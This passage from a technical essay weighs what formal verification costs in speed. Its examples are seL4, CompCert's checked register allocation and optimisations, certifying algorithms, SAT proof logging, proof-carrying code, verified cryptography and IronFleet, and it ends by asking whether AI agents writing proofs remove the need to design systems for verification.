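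A proof that assumes a narrower setting requires no change to the system, but it guarantees nothing to people who cannot accept that setting. *Rely-guarantee Reasoning about Concurrent Memory Management* (2023) criticises kernel proofs for relying on such assumptions, and says that seL4's team changed the earlier L4 design in a way that ruled out concurrency inside the kernel. This criticism is only partly fair, because Klein and colleagues point out that L4 kernels traditionally ran most operations without interruption anyway to improve their average speed.

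Some design choices helped both the proof and the engineering. An event-based design with a single kernel stack saves memory, which is why other L4 kernels had already adopted it. seL4's team also wrote a tool that generates code for packing several small values into one machine word, along with proofs that the code is correct. On ARM, this code was smaller and faster than what GCC produced for C's built-in bitfields. Invariants can also speed up a program, because programmers can leave out a check once they have proved that it would always succeed.

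Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *CortenMM*, looked for the same kind of double benefit in memory management. Systems such as Linux describe a program's memory twice, once in software and once in the page tables that the hardware reads. *CortenMM* attributes both poor speed and subtle concurrency bugs to the need to keep the two descriptions in step, and proposes a new design to address both problems.

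seL4's success is weaker evidence for systems with a less suitable starting point. L4's designers had already made their kernels small and their operations short, for reasons unrelated to proof. A team starting with a large conventional kernel would have to make many of those changes first, and could lose features that its users depend on.

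## Can the search stay unverified if its answers are checked?

For a few difficult tasks, CompCert uses unproved code to propose an answer and a much simpler proved program to accept or reject it. This is the closest working counterpart to a proof-gated agent.

### How CompCert checks its register allocation

A compiler has to decide where the finished program will keep each intermediate value. Values that don't fit in registers go into memory, which is much slower. Two values can share a register only if the program never needs both at once.

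    t1 = first input
    t2 = second input
    t3 = t1 + t2
    t4 = t3 × t2

After computing t3, this program still needs t2 but not t1, so t3 can reuse t1's register but not t2's. The compiler records such conflicts in a graph, with a point for each value and a line between any two values that can't share a register. Choosing registers then means colouring the points so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Two colours are enough here. For large graphs, finding a colouring with few colours is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case, so compilers use heuristics.

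CompCert's heuristic is ordinary code that nobody has proved correct. When it has finished, a checker that Leroy wrote and proved in Coq tests three conditions:

1. Any two values that conflict are in different places.
2. No value is in a register that it has to avoid, such as one that a function call may overwrite.
3. Each value is in a place of the right type, for whole numbers or for floating-point numbers.

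Leroy still had to prove that the graph contains every necessary line, and that any colouring that meets the conditions preserves the program's behaviour. The main step was to show that every value the program still needs is the same before and after the translation. Values it no longer needs may differ, which is why t3 can overwrite t1. He didn't have to prove anything about how the heuristic finds a colouring. By Leroy's count, this part of the compiler contains 544 lines of unproved code and 303 lines of proved code. Checking the answers made the proof smaller, but the statements and proofs still come to about 1,540 lines.

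If the checker rejects a colouring, CompCert stops with an error, because a rejection means that the heuristic has a bug. For an optimisation, which turns a program S into a faster program C in the same language, Leroy describes a gentler response:

    if Validate(S, C) then C else S

The compiler keeps the original code whenever the check fails, just as the suggester-verifier agent takes its default action. After a rejection, the program still works but without the speedup. With either response, an unproved compiler and a proved checker together satisfy the same theorem as a proved compiler. *Translation validation* means checking each translation afterwards instead of proving the translator correct.

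### An optimisation that guesses its own invariants

*Simple, light, yet formally verified, global common subexpression elimination* (Monniaux and Six, 2021) applies the pattern to an optimization that CompCert had previously done only in a limited way. If a program computes a + b twice and neither number has changed, the compiler can reuse the first result. CompCert looked for such repetitions only where no separate paths through the code joined, partly because it was hard to combine the facts known on each path efficiently.

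Monniaux and Six gave this work to an unproved analysis, which labels each point in the program with equations such as x = a + b. A proved checker then tests the labels. It checks that there are no equations at the start of a function, where nothing is known yet, and that for each instruction leading from point p to point q, the equations at p and the effect of the instruction imply the equations at q. If both checks succeed, the equations are invariants, meaning they hold on every path, however many times the program repeats a loop. The compiler can then safely replace the second a + b with x.

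Another piece of unproved code copies the first iteration of a loop and puts it in front of the loop, so that results that don't change between iterations are available when the loop starts. The unproved code also produces a map from each copied instruction to its original, and a proved checker compares the two. A bug in the unproved code can make the program slower but not incorrect.

Together, the two changes made programs 10% to 20% faster on average, depending on the processor. On one processor, the compiled files also grew by about 5%. The new elimination step has about 2,700 lines, plus 1,500 for a reusable library. Another team's more general optimiser for CompCert has about 53,000 lines.

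Checking can be slow, however. In 2009 Leroy expected to add lazy code motion, another optimisation with a proved checker, to CompCert soon. Monniaux and Six report that it was never added, in particular because it was too slow on large functions. One analysis it relied on took time proportional to the cube of the function's size.

### Answers that come with their own evidence

A colouring is easy to check because it is its own evidence. But if a program answers only that no colouring exists, the user has nothing to check. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) studies programs that return evidence, called a *certificate*, with every answer.

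Their first example is a program that decides whether a graph is bipartite, meaning that its points can be coloured with two colours so that every line joins points of different colours. The certificate is such a colouring if the answer is yes, and a closed path with an odd number of lines if it is no. Colours have to alternate along the path, so after an odd number of steps the starting point would need both colours.

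The program finds these certificates with almost no extra work. In each separate piece of the graph, it colours one point red, its neighbours green, their neighbours red and so on, and records where each point got its colour from. If it then finds a line between two points of the same colour, it traces both back to the start. The two traces are either both even or both odd in length, so their total length is even, and adding the line makes it odd.

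To trust the program's answers, users have to understand why an odd closed path rules out two colours. They don't have to know why every graph that needs more than two colours contains such a path, because that only affects whether the program can always find a certificate, and therefore how useful it is.

Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher adopted this approach for LEDA, a library of algorithms, after releasing a faulty program for testing whether a graph can be drawn without crossing lines. The program has 900 lines and its checkers have 130. A program for pairing up points in a graph has 280 lines and its checker has 26. Producing and checking certificates adds negligible running time to the two-colour test, but makes the test for crossing lines 2 to 10 times slower.

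McConnell and colleagues also prove that any deterministic program can be turned into one that returns certificates, provided someone already has a formal proof that the program halts on every input and always gives a correct answer. That condition is demanding, but the conversion increases running time and working memory by at most a constant factor. The certificate consists of the program's text, the proof and a record of the computation. The checker verifies the proof and replays the record.

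The theorem guarantees less for programs that only have to work on certain inputs, such as binary search, which needs a sorted list. The new program may run forever on an invalid input, and its certificate shows that the input was invalid or the answer is correct, without showing which. McConnell and colleagues prove that for some tasks no program can do better.

The theorem doesn't help with an unverified search, because it requires the proof that checking the answers was supposed to avoid. The researchers agree that the construction isn't practical, but they take it as encouragement to look for natural certificates like the odd closed path. Someone has to invent these certificates separately for each problem.

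### What certificates cost in modern solvers

SAT solvers are the most developed example of untrusted search with checked answers. If a formula can be true, the solver gives values that make it true. Otherwise it writes out a proof that no such values exist, a practice called *proof logging*.

Because the answers can be checked, the solver can come from any source. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) had AI agents write a new solver for each of 189 families of formulas, at an average cost of $37. One solver recognises formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and shows that there are more rooks than the rows can hold. Such a solver may be useless or wrong on other formulas, which would be unacceptable if its users had to trust it.

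Green and colleagues found that, without checking, the new solvers were on average 12 times faster than established general ones, and with checking they were 5 times faster. They were at least 100 times faster on 27% of the families without checking and on 14% with it. Checking therefore more than halved the average speedup, but the unverified search was still much faster than the established solvers. A solver that combined more than a hundred of the prototypes won the SAT track of the 2026 SAT Competition.

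A proof's format strongly affects how long it takes to check. Older checkers often had to search for the earlier facts that justified each step. In newer formats such as LRAT, the solver lists those facts as hints. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) reports that checking these proofs has become faster than finding them with CaDiCaL, a leading solver.

Checking is much slower for optimisation problems, where the certificate also has to show that no better answer exists. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving* (2025) measured a solver that tries to satisfy as many conditions as possible. Writing the proof added 19% to the median solving time, but a tenth of the problems took more than 4.6 times as long. Checking the proof took a median of 43 times as long as solving, which the paper describes as too slow for practical use. In *Certifying Pareto-Optimality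 in Multi-Objective Maximum Satisfiability* (2025), which deals with several goals at once, checking took on average 10 to 30 times as long as solving.

The overheads were lower in *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025). Proof logging added a median overhead of 10.7%, and checking took about 6 times as long as solving. The solver solved 746 problems without proof logging and 741 with it, and the checker finished 712 of the proofs within ten hours each. A user who accepted only checked answers would have lost 34 of the 746, or about 5%. This is a small example of a provability gap, measured in lost answers rather than lost value.

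Fast checking was not a goal in any of these three papers, so the figures will probably fall. The checks have already caught nine cases where the commercial solver Gurobi wrongly reported that it had found the best answer, and four wrong results from another solver.

Proving the checker correct can slow it down as well. *Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting* (2025) compared a proved checker with an unproved prototype. On problems that took the prototype more than a tenth of a second, the proved one was typically 3.5 times slower. Speed also depends on where the check runs. *PBLean* (2026) reports that CakePB, a separate program with its own correctness proof, checked one problem in under a second, while checking it inside Lean took about 200 seconds. The slower method produces a Lean theorem that other proofs can use, so an agent that needs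 a solver's answer as one step in a larger proof might have to use it.

A proof about the checker also has to cover everything up to the verdict that the user sees. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents built solver checkers with correctness proofs, and tests with deliberate faults revealed a gap in one of the proofs. A version with two exit commands swapped still passed verification, yet it printed "verified" every time it rejected a proof. Extending the correctness proof to cover the printed message fixed this. McConnell and colleagues warn of a similar problem with the input, which an untrusted program may alter, so the checker needs a protected copy of the original question.

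### Programs that carry their own proofs

A kernel can apply the same idea to a program that a user wants to run inside it. Necula and Lee (1996) called this *proof-carrying code* in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*. The kernel's designers publish a safety policy, and the programmer attaches a proof that the code obeys it. The kernel works out from the code what must be proved, then checks that the attached proof proves it. If someone changes the code afterwards, the old proof will normally fail, and it can pass only if the changed code still obeys the policy.

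Necula and Lee tested this on packet filters, small programs that decide which network messages an application receives. They wrote four filters, each with 8 to 47 hand-tuned machine instructions. The code and proof together took up about 400 to 1,000 bytes, and the proof was about three times as large as the code. Their own simple prover took 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof once the programmers had given it enough facts about arithmetic. The kernel's checker, about five pages of C, checked a proof in 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds, thousands of times faster than the prover found one.

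The proved filters then ran without any safety checks. The table compares one of them with three other ways to protect the kernel.

| Alternative | How it protects the kernel | Packets before the proved filter is faster overall | Time saved per packet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Packet Filter | Interprets the filter and checks it as it runs | 1,200 | about 1.4 microseconds |
| Modula-3, a safe programming language | Adds checks where the compiler can't rule out an error | 10,500 | about 0.16 microseconds |
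| Software fault isolation | Adds checks to the machine code | 28,000 | about 0.06 microseconds |

The last column shows the 1.71 milliseconds spent checking this filter's proof divided by the number of packets. Across all four filters, the interpreted versions were about ten times slower than the proved ones. At the test network's rate of about 1,000 packets a second, the time saved by the proved filter made up for the time spent checking its proof in under half a minute, even compared with the next-fastest method.

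A filter needs one proof and then runs millions of times, but a proof-gated agent may need a new proof for an action it takes only once, so it may not be able to spread the work of proof in this way. The filters' proofs also established only a safety property, that the code reads and writes only permitted memory and always finishes, so a filter that discarded every packet would have passed.

Proofs are harder to produce for larger programs. Necula and Lee had to write an invariant by hand for the loop in a 39-instruction checksum routine, which ran twice as fast as the standard version. They also warn that proofs can grow exponentially with the size of the program, mainly when it contains long sequences of conditions. Stating extra invariants at intermediate points can prevent this. A programmer who can't find a proof can also add run-time checks that make the proof easier, though they slow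 the program.

### Good answers that fail the check

In the register example, a heuristic that put all four values in separate places in memory would meet CompCert's three conditions, but the program would be needlessly slow. A solver has to supply different evidence to show that an answer is the best. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) checks correctness and optimality separately for plans of action. One check confirms that a plan works and what it costs, and another uses a certificate to confirm that no plan could cost less. The suggester-verifier agent doesn't require this second kind of evidence, so a mediocre action can pass its check.

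Some correct answers have no short certificate. *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (2026) notes that the standard kind of proof that a formula can't be true may grow exponentially with the size of the formula. McConnell and colleagues give a more general limit. If every yes or no answer to a question has a certificate of moderate size that a program can check quickly, the question belongs to the class NP ∩ coNP. Most computer scientists believe that many important problems, including SAT, lie outside this class.

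For other problems, a certificate exists but takes longer to find than the answer. When McConnell and colleagues wrote, programs could decide in time proportional to a graph's size whether removing two points could disconnect it. The best methods that also gave a certificate took time proportional to the square of the number of points.

A checker may also reject correct answers because it can't establish that they are correct. No checker can recognise every pair of programs that behave identically, so translation validation has to reject some correct translations. Monniaux and Six, who favour proved compilers, suspect that this limitation is why the method used to compare seL4's machine code with its C code hasn't spread to other programs. The method has to be tuned to the compiler, and some optimisations may make it fail.

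Linux developers know this problem from eBPF, a successor to the Berkeley Packet Filter that lets users load small programs into the kernel. These programs carry no proof, so the kernel's verifier has to follow the possible paths through the code and establish by itself that every memory access is safe. Developers often complain that it rejects safe programs, for example because the compiler has rearranged a bounds check into a form the verifier can't analyze. They add a redundant check or rewrite the code until it passes, which is design for verifiability on a small scale.

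A certificate can supply the reasons that such a verifier fails to find, but only if the certificate's language can express them. *RPX* (2026) checks whether AI agents have correctly rewritten optimisation problems into forms that are easier to solve. Its certificate language can't express some correct rewrites, and accepting them would require new rules in the checker. Nobody has formally verified that checker yet, so each new rule adds to what its users have to trust.

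## Does a system built for proof keep its performance?

When the UCLA team simplified a kernel for proof in the 1970s, the kernel became about ten times slower. The seL4 team wanted to lose far less speed. According to *Performance*, the seL4 Foundation's page of benchmark results, the team's goal from the start of the verification was to perform no more than 10% worse than the fastest kernels of the time.

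Whether a verified system meets such a goal depends on the *baseline*, the unverified system that people would otherwise use. A simple way to compare the two is the *speed kept*:

    speed kept = time the baseline takes ÷ time the verified system takes

At 100%, the verified system is exactly as fast as the baseline. Above 100%, it is faster.

### Sending a message on seL4

A microkernel depends on fast messages between programs, so developers usually judge it by how many processor cycles it needs to deliver an empty message one way, when all the necessary code and data are already in the processor's cache. Klein and colleagues compared seL4 with OKL4, another L4 kernel, sold by a company that also employed Heiser. In 2014, they updated the figures for the same 532 MHz ARM processor.

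| Kernel | Cycles per message | Speed kept |
|---|---|---|
| OKL4, hand-written assembly (baseline) | 206 | 100% |
| OKL4, ordinary C | 756 | 27% |
| seL4 in 2009, optimised C, not yet proved | 224 | 92% |
| seL4 after the team fixed faults found by the proof | 259 | 80% |
| seL4 in 2014, proved | 227 | 91% |
| seL4 in 2014, fastest unproved version | 188 | 110% |

The optimised versions of seL4 use a *fast path*, a short, separate route through the kernel for the most common kind of message. When the team tried to prove the fast path correct, they found a few faults in rare cases. Fixing them required extra checks that added 35 cycles, so the 2009 version had been fast partly because it left out checks it needed. Unverified baselines may have the same unfair advantage, and nobody has proved that OKL4's 206 cycles include every necessary check.

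Further tuning brought the proved version down to 227 cycles. That is 10.2% more cycles than OKL4, or 9.3% less speed, so seL4 met its goal narrowly, and only when measured by speed.

The gap between 227 and 188 cycles is better evidence of how much proof slows a system, because both figures come from the same kernel on the same processor. The proved version kept 83% of the unproved version's speed. Klein and colleagues saw no fundamental reason why they couldn't prove the remaining optimisations. In this case, speed was lost mostly to save labour. Many of the optimisations gained little and suited only one generation of processors, so proving them wasn't always worth the work.

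The loss is also small for a whole system. If programs send 100,000 messages a second, the extra 39 cycles per message add up to 3.9 million cycles, or 0.7% of what this processor can do in a second.

The seL4 Foundation's figures from 1 December 2026 cover newer processors. A program sends a call to a service, and the service sends back a reply.

| Processor | Call, cycles | Reply, cycles | Is the fast path proved? |
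|---|---|---|---|
| ARM Cortex-A9, 32-bit | 372 | 354 | Yes |
| ARM Cortex-A57, 64-bit | 419 | 431 | Yes |
| Intel Skylake, 64-bit | 741 | 599 | No |
| Intel Haswell, 64-bit | 801 | 647 | No |
| SiFive U54 (RISC-V), 64-bit | 735 | 776 | In progress |

The last column comes from the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, which lists what the proofs cover on each type of processor. The Foundation ran all the benchmarks with the fast path switched on, so the Intel figures measure a kernel whose fastest code the proofs don't cover. Even the Cortex-A9 figures seem to come from a slightly different build than the proved one. The proved build for that board doesn't support floating-point numbers, but the benchmark's calling program has them enabled.

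Cycle counts are comparable only on the same processor with the same settings, so these counts don't show that seL4 has become slower since 2014. For example, Trustworthy Systems' *Microkernel Performance Metrics* gives 301 cycles for a 32-bit version of seL4 on a Haswell processor in 2013, while a 64-bit version now takes 647 to 801 cycles on the same model.

The Foundation also says that seL4 outperforms all other microkernels by a factor of 2 to 10 on key benchmarks, though the project acknowledges that independent comparisons are scarce. A more useful baseline is the minimum number of cycles the hardware requires to pass a message. Any kernel has to enter the kernel, save and restore a minimum of data, and switch between the two programs' page tables. On the project's mailing list, Heiser (2024) cited an independent, peer-reviewed measurement that put seL4's messages at only about 20%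 above this minimum. If that is right, no unverified kernel can pass messages much faster.

### Responding to an interrupt

seL4 did much worse on a different measure, the longest time that a device may have to wait for a response. This matters in real-time systems, where a late response can be as bad as a wrong one. The long delays come from the decision to check for interrupts at only a few points in the kernel.

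Klein and colleagues used the kernel's machine code to calculate an upper bound on the delay. Their first analysis gave about one second. After they added more points for checking and redesigned the scheduler, the bound fell to 481 microseconds. The longest delay they observed was 95 microseconds, but no test is guaranteed to trigger the worst case.

The team analysed QNX, a commercial real-time system, with the same tools and got 41 microseconds. They estimated that seL4 could reach about 60 microseconds if it did not have to be verified. On these figures, seL4 kept only about 12% of its own achievable speed for interrupts, compared with 91% of the baseline's speed for messages. The team accepted this because the additional points would have needed invariants that were hard to prove and took a lot of work.

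Many real-time systems, though not all, can tolerate a delay of half a millisecond. Klein and colleagues also defended their choice by arguing that, since their own invariants were so hard to prove, a kernel that can be interrupted anywhere would be hard to free of concurrency bugs. The QNX baseline may therefore contain undetected faults.

These bounds apply to processors that are now mostly obsolete, and ARM has stopped publishing the instruction timings that the analysis needs. Heiser wrote in March 2026 that the team had recently re-established the analysis for 64-bit RISC-V processors. But according to Sillitoe (2026), that analysis still uses placeholder values for instruction timings and for the number of times each loop repeats, so there is no reliable current bound to compare with the old ones.

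### What the verified versions of seL4 exclude

Most modern processors have several cores that can run programs at the same time, but the proofs about seL4 apply only to a single core. On an eight-core processor, a system covered by the proofs can use only one core, so work that could be divided perfectly among all eight loses up to seven eighths of its possible speed. Message-passing benchmarks don't measure this loss.

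Extending seL4's proofs to multicore is hard because they assume that each request to the kernel finishes without interference. Lewis (2024) explains in *seL4 Multikernel Roadmap and Concurrency Verification* that a second core breaks this assumption in two ways. A program can change memory while the kernel is running on the other core, and both cores can run kernel code at once. The existing proofs, more than a million lines written for a single core, are ones the team wants to reuse as much as possible.

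seL4 already has an unverified multicore version, in which all the cores share one kernel and use locks to take turns. For the verified version, the developers plan a *multikernel*, which runs a separate copy of the kernel on each core and gives each copy its own fixed part of the memory. The copies never interact, so much of the single-core proof should still apply. Mcleod, in *Multiprocessing on seL4 with verified kernels*, lists the main disadvantage, which is that programs have to organise communication between cores themselves instead of leaving it to the kernel. The fixed division of memory also makes the system less flexible.

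In 2014, Klein and colleagues had an experimental multicore version of seL4 and a formal argument that extended large parts of the proof to it, but by late October 2026 the seL4 Foundation had not announced a proof for any multicore version. The Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules the multikernel proof for completion in the third quarter of 2028.

The verified versions also leave out the kernel's start-up code and the hardware that limits which parts of memory a device can reach. Other gaps have closed. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reported in 2026 that the company Proofcraft had proved the functional correctness of the version for real-time systems on RISC-V and completed the security proofs for 64-bit ARM. On RISC-V, the real-time version delivers messages at about the same speed as the standard one, but its extra features still slow down signals. Sending a simple signal to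 another program takes 3,952 cycles instead of 1,188.

Users can switch on the missing features, but they then run code without a proof. The Foundation devoted release 17.0.0 to fixing problems in unverified versions of seL4 and checking the code that the proofs don't cover. Several of the problems, which the AI company Anthropic had reported, affected security.

### How CompCert can be both slower and faster

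CompCert is usually compared with GCC, which has several optimisation levels. Level 0 does almost no optimisation, level 1 includes the basic methods, and level 2 is common for finished software. According to CompCert's manual, programs compiled with CompCert for 64-bit ARM processors run about twice as fast as GCC's at level 0 and about 90% as fast as GCC 11's at level 1.

A program that takes 100 seconds to run when compiled with GCC at optimization level 0 would take about 50 seconds with CompCert and about 45 with GCC at level 1. Switching to CompCert would therefore make the program about 5 seconds slower for a team that could have used level 1, but about 50 seconds faster for a team restricted to level 0.

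Monniaux and Six tested their own extended version of CompCert against the harder baseline, level 2. The table gives the extra cycles that programs needed compared with GCC.

| Processor | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| ARM Cortex-A53 | +10% | −23% to +87% |
| Kalray KV3 | +8% | −13% to +88% |
| Intel Xeon | +21% | −3% to +189% |
| Rocket (RISC-V) | +29% | 0% to +184% |

The average depends on the choice of test programs. For the Cortex-A53, 29 of the 34 programs are short numerical routines, mostly on tables of numbers, and five are full applications. For those five, the geometric mean of the published figures is about 20% more cycles than with GCC, twice the overall average. A program that solves logical formulas needed about 37% more.

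The most extreme results come from single routines. In CompCert's worst result, the code compiled by GCC took little more than half as many cycles as the code compiled by CompCert. Monniaux and Six found several optimisations in GCC that CompCert lacked. For example, when a program read a table entry by entry, CompCert's code calculated each address with a multiplication, although it is usually faster to add a fixed amount to the previous address.

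Further verified optimisations can reduce such losses. Those that Monniaux and Six added cut cycles on the Cortex-A53 by 16% on average. Without them, code from their compiler would have needed about 31% more cycles than GCC's, instead of 10%. *Optimizations and security in the CompCert verified compiler* (Bonneau, Boulmé and colleagues, 2023), from the same group, describes adding the faster method for addresses and a better ordering of instructions. As with seL4's fast path, part of the speed was lost because nobody had yet done the necessary proof work.

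Airbus engineers had a much weaker baseline, because they couldn't use an ordinary compiler's optimisations in flight-control software. *Formally verified optimizing compilation in ACG-based flight control software* (Bedin França, Blazy and colleagues, 2012) attributes this to aviation rules, which require developers to show that the machine code matches the source code. The program in the study had about 3,600 automatically generated files, built from 145 standard components such as filters. Without optimisation, the compiler translated each component into one of a few fixed patterns, and engineers could check each pattern once. An optimising compiler may combine neighbouring components, so the same component could appear in a different form every time.

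CompCert's proof gave the engineers another way to show that the two versions match. When they compiled the whole program with CompCert, the upper bound on each task's running time fell by 10.6% on average, and the machine code shrank by 13.8%. This was mainly because CompCert kept values in registers, while the old compiler wrote each component's inputs and outputs to memory. The files with the longest running times improved by only 3.8%, because they often spent most of their time waiting for other hardware.

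These figures are calculated bounds, so they aren't directly comparable with the doubling in speed over GCC's level 0. The engineers also hadn't yet worked out how to satisfy the rules with CompCert. CompCert's qualification for an ATR flight computer in 2026 suggests that this was possible, though only after a lot of extra work.

seL4's developers tried CompCert as well. Monniaux and Six report that the resulting kernel was too slow, and a reply on the project's forum, *Compiling seL4 with CompCert*, confirms that performance got worse, though neither gives a figure. The reply adds that CompCert wouldn't have completed the chain of proof anyway, because its proof uses a different logic from seL4's and may interpret the C language differently. The team kept GCC and relied on its own proof about the machine code instead. Airbus had to give up optimisation if it did without a proved compiler,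 but the seL4 team didn't.

### When proof makes code faster

Programmers often avoid an optimisation because they can't be sure it is correct. A proof can remove that doubt, and some of the best examples come from cryptography.

Curve25519, a widely used method for agreeing on secret keys, does arithmetic with numbers of up to 255 bits. A processor handles 64 bits at a time, so fast programs split each number into five digits of 51 bits and store each digit in a 64-bit word:

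    5 × 51 = 255        64 − 51 = 13 spare bits

In written addition, we carry whenever a digit gets too big. If a program stores each digit in a word with 13 spare bits, it can add up to 2^13 = 8,192 digits before the word can overflow, so it can skip most carries. This is much faster, but skipping one carry too many gives wrong results, possibly for so few inputs that random testing never finds one. A proof that no word can overflow for any input lets the programmer safely remove every unnecessary carry.

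In *Simple High-Level Code for Cryptographic Arithmetic* (2019), Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues describe Fiat Cryptography, a project that automates the writing of verified code for cryptographic arithmetic. They wrote general methods for arithmetic with large numbers and proved them correct in Coq. Their tool specialises a method for a particular curve and processor, and produces C code along with a proof. They generated competitive code for 80 number systems and describe some of it as the "fastest-known C code", though hand-written assembly was still faster for some curves. Google included code from the project in BoringSSL, the cryptographic library behind Chrome.

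The choice of baseline matters here too. HACL\* is a cryptographic library that its developers proved correct in the language F\* and then translated into C. Zinzindohoué, Bhargavan and colleagues (2017) report in *HACL\** that it was as fast as the fastest C code in the popular libraries OpenSSL and libsodium. It was 1.1 to 5.7 times slower than the fastest hand-optimised assembly, so it kept between 18% and 91% of the speed. Mozilla compared the HACL\* version of Curve25519 with the code already in Firefox, and reported in *Verified cryptography for Firefox 57* (2017) that the HACL\* version was more than 20% faster on 64-bit machines.

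Amazon's library s2n-bignum avoids the loss from using C, because its developers write it in assembly and prove the machine code correct. Amazon Science's *Formal verification makes RSA faster — and faster to deploy* (2024) describes new code for RSA, a common method for digital signatures, on Amazon's Graviton2 processor. A tool rearranged the instructions to suit the processor, which made the code fast but very hard for people to check. The engineers proved that it was still correct. The new code produced 33% to 94% more signatures per second than the old, depending on key length. Most of the gain came from the optimisations, which could in principle have been used without a proof, but the proof made them much safer to use.

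Amazon's authorization engine is a larger system than any of these. It checks whether a request to Amazon's cloud services is allowed, and it runs about a billion times a second. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers spent four years writing a new engine in Dafny, then translated it into Java. They compared its decisions with the old engine's on 10^15 real requests. They deployed the new engine in 2024, and it was three times as fast as the old one.

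We can't tell how much of that factor of three is due to the proof. The engineers replaced an old program with a new one, and a careful rewrite might have been faster without any proof. But a single wrong decision by the program could expose a customer's data, and the proof gave Amazon a reason to accept a rewrite and the later optimisations.

### A distributed system that fell behind

In *IronFleet* (2015), Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues at Microsoft built and verified two systems that run across several machines. IronRSL keeps copies of a service on several machines so the service keeps working if one of them fails. Its highest throughput was up to 2.4 times lower than that of an unverified program using a similar method. IronKV, which stores data and looks it up on request, achieved 25% to 75% of the throughput of Redis, a popular system written in C.

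Some of this loss probably comes from a rule that made the proof easier. Steps on different machines can overlap in a huge number of ways. To avoid considering all of them, the researchers required each machine to work in a loop and, in every pass, to finish receiving messages before it sends any. The proof can then treat each pass as if it happened at a single moment, but the rule also limits how a machine can overlap its own work.

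Other differences between the systems had nothing to do with proof. The researchers wrote theirs in Dafny and translated them into C#, which is often slower than C, and Redis had benefited from years of tuning. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much performance an equally experienced team would have lost through verification alone.

### The cases together

The table uses the definition of "speed kept" given at the beginning. For throughput, it is the verified system's throughput divided by the baseline's. The figures for the UCLA kernel and Hyperkernel come from the comparison of design choices.

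| Verified system | Baseline | Speed kept | Given up or left out of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, messages | OKL4, assembly | 91% | More than one core |
| seL4, messages | Unproved seL4 | 83% | Some processor-specific tuning |
| seL4, longest interrupt delay | Estimate for seL4 without proof | about 12% | Interruption at most points in the kernel |
| UCLA kernel (1970s) | The kernel without its simplifications | about 10% | Most of the proof, which the team never finished |
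| Hyperkernel, simplest request | Linux | about 25% | Threads, shared pages, more than one core |
| CompCert | GCC 11, level 1 | about 90% | Loop optimisations |
| CompCert, extended | GCC, level 2, on Cortex-A53 | 91% on average, 53% to 130% | Advanced loop optimisations |
| CompCert, flight control | Compiler without optimisation | 112% | Nothing compared with the baseline |
| HACL\* | Fastest C code | about 100% | Hand-written assembly |
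| HACL\* | Fastest assembly | 18% to 91% | Hand-written assembly |
| HACL\* Curve25519 | Firefox's earlier code | more than 120% | Nothing reported |
| Fiat Cryptography | Other C code | about 100% or more | Hand-written assembly |
| s2n-bignum, RSA | Amazon's earlier code | 133% to 194% | Tuned for one processor |
| Amazon's authorization engine | Its predecessor | about 300% | Nothing, as it had to make the same decisions |
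| IronRSL | Similar unverified program | at least 42% | Free ordering of sending and receiving |
| IronKV | Redis | 25% to 75% | Free ordering of sending and receiving |

An average over these rows would be meaningless, because the baselines range from the fastest known assembly to a compiler with its optimisations switched off. Apart from the best single programs for the extended CompCert, all the results above 110% come from comparisons with code or a compiler that an organisation was already using. That is the right baseline for deciding whether to switch to the verified version. To measure how much speed is lost by building for proof, we need to compare with the best unverified alternative, and against strong alternatives the result is usually below 100%.

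On that stricter test, a verified system often keeps 80% to 90% of the speed for ordinary computation on a single core. The losses are much larger when a system has to respond quickly at any moment, use several cores or coordinate several machines. In all three cases, events can overlap in many orders, and the designers made the proof manageable by ruling out some of them.

### Were these systems suitable from the start?

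People rarely choose to verify a system that looks hopeless, so published results may overstate how much speed a typical system would keep. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 out of 100 systems would keep 90% of their speed and the other 60 would keep only 30%. The average across all 100 would be 54%, but if teams finished only the promising 40, the published average would be 90%.

There are good reasons to suspect such an effect. L4 kernels already suited proof before anyone attempted one, and cryptographic routines suit it even better because they are short, rarely change, and have published standards that define exactly what they should compute. Programmers also avoid letting a secret number influence which instructions run, since an attacker could otherwise learn about the secret by timing the code. The resulting code has few branches, which makes it easier to prove correct. IronFleet's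 programs were less suited to proof, and they were also slower than their baselines.

Researchers also choose what to measure. seL4's developers have good reasons to concentrate on messages, but L4 designers had already spent years making messages fast. The interrupt figures alone would give a very different impression of the same kernel.

Selection can't explain everything, though. Amazon and Airbus chose their programs because their businesses needed them, not because they were easy to prove correct. Still, Amazon's engineers found it more effective to write a new engine in Dafny than to prove the existing Java program correct, and Airbus's program already had a very regular structure. A suitable design was part of the reason both projects succeeded.

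Comparing two versions of the same system removes much of the selection effect, because both are equally suited to proof. The unproved seL4 was about 20% faster at sending messages than the proved one. But both versions share an overall design that the team chose partly to make the proof easier, so the comparison measures only the performance lost in proving a finished design, not the performance lost in designing for proof. The interrupt estimate includes the effect of one of those design choices, and the loss there is far larger. Nobody has built the kernel the seL4 team would have designed if they hadn't intended to prove it.

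The claim that a system designed for verification keeps most of its performance is therefore well supported only for small systems with precise specifications and little concurrency, and only when the team has enough time to prove the important optimisations too. The few figures available for other systems are mostly much worse, and systems that nobody has tried to verify could lose even more performance.

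## Do AI agents make it unnecessary to design for proof?

Verified systems have often lost speed or features because nobody had time to prove a more ambitious design correct. In 2026, AI agents began to write proofs far longer than human teams would attempt. If agents can do the proof work that people had no time for, designers may no longer need to simplify systems so that they can be verified.

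Two projects from that year come close to testing this. In one, agents took a little over three months to verify a kernel that had not been designed for proof. In the other, they took four weeks to write and verify a small JavaScript engine designed for verification. A small system therefore no longer needs a special design for a proof to be practical. But people still had to work out how to structure the proofs and what the theorems should say, and some serious mistakes in that work went unnoticed for a while because every proof was valid.

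### A kernel that nobody designed for proof

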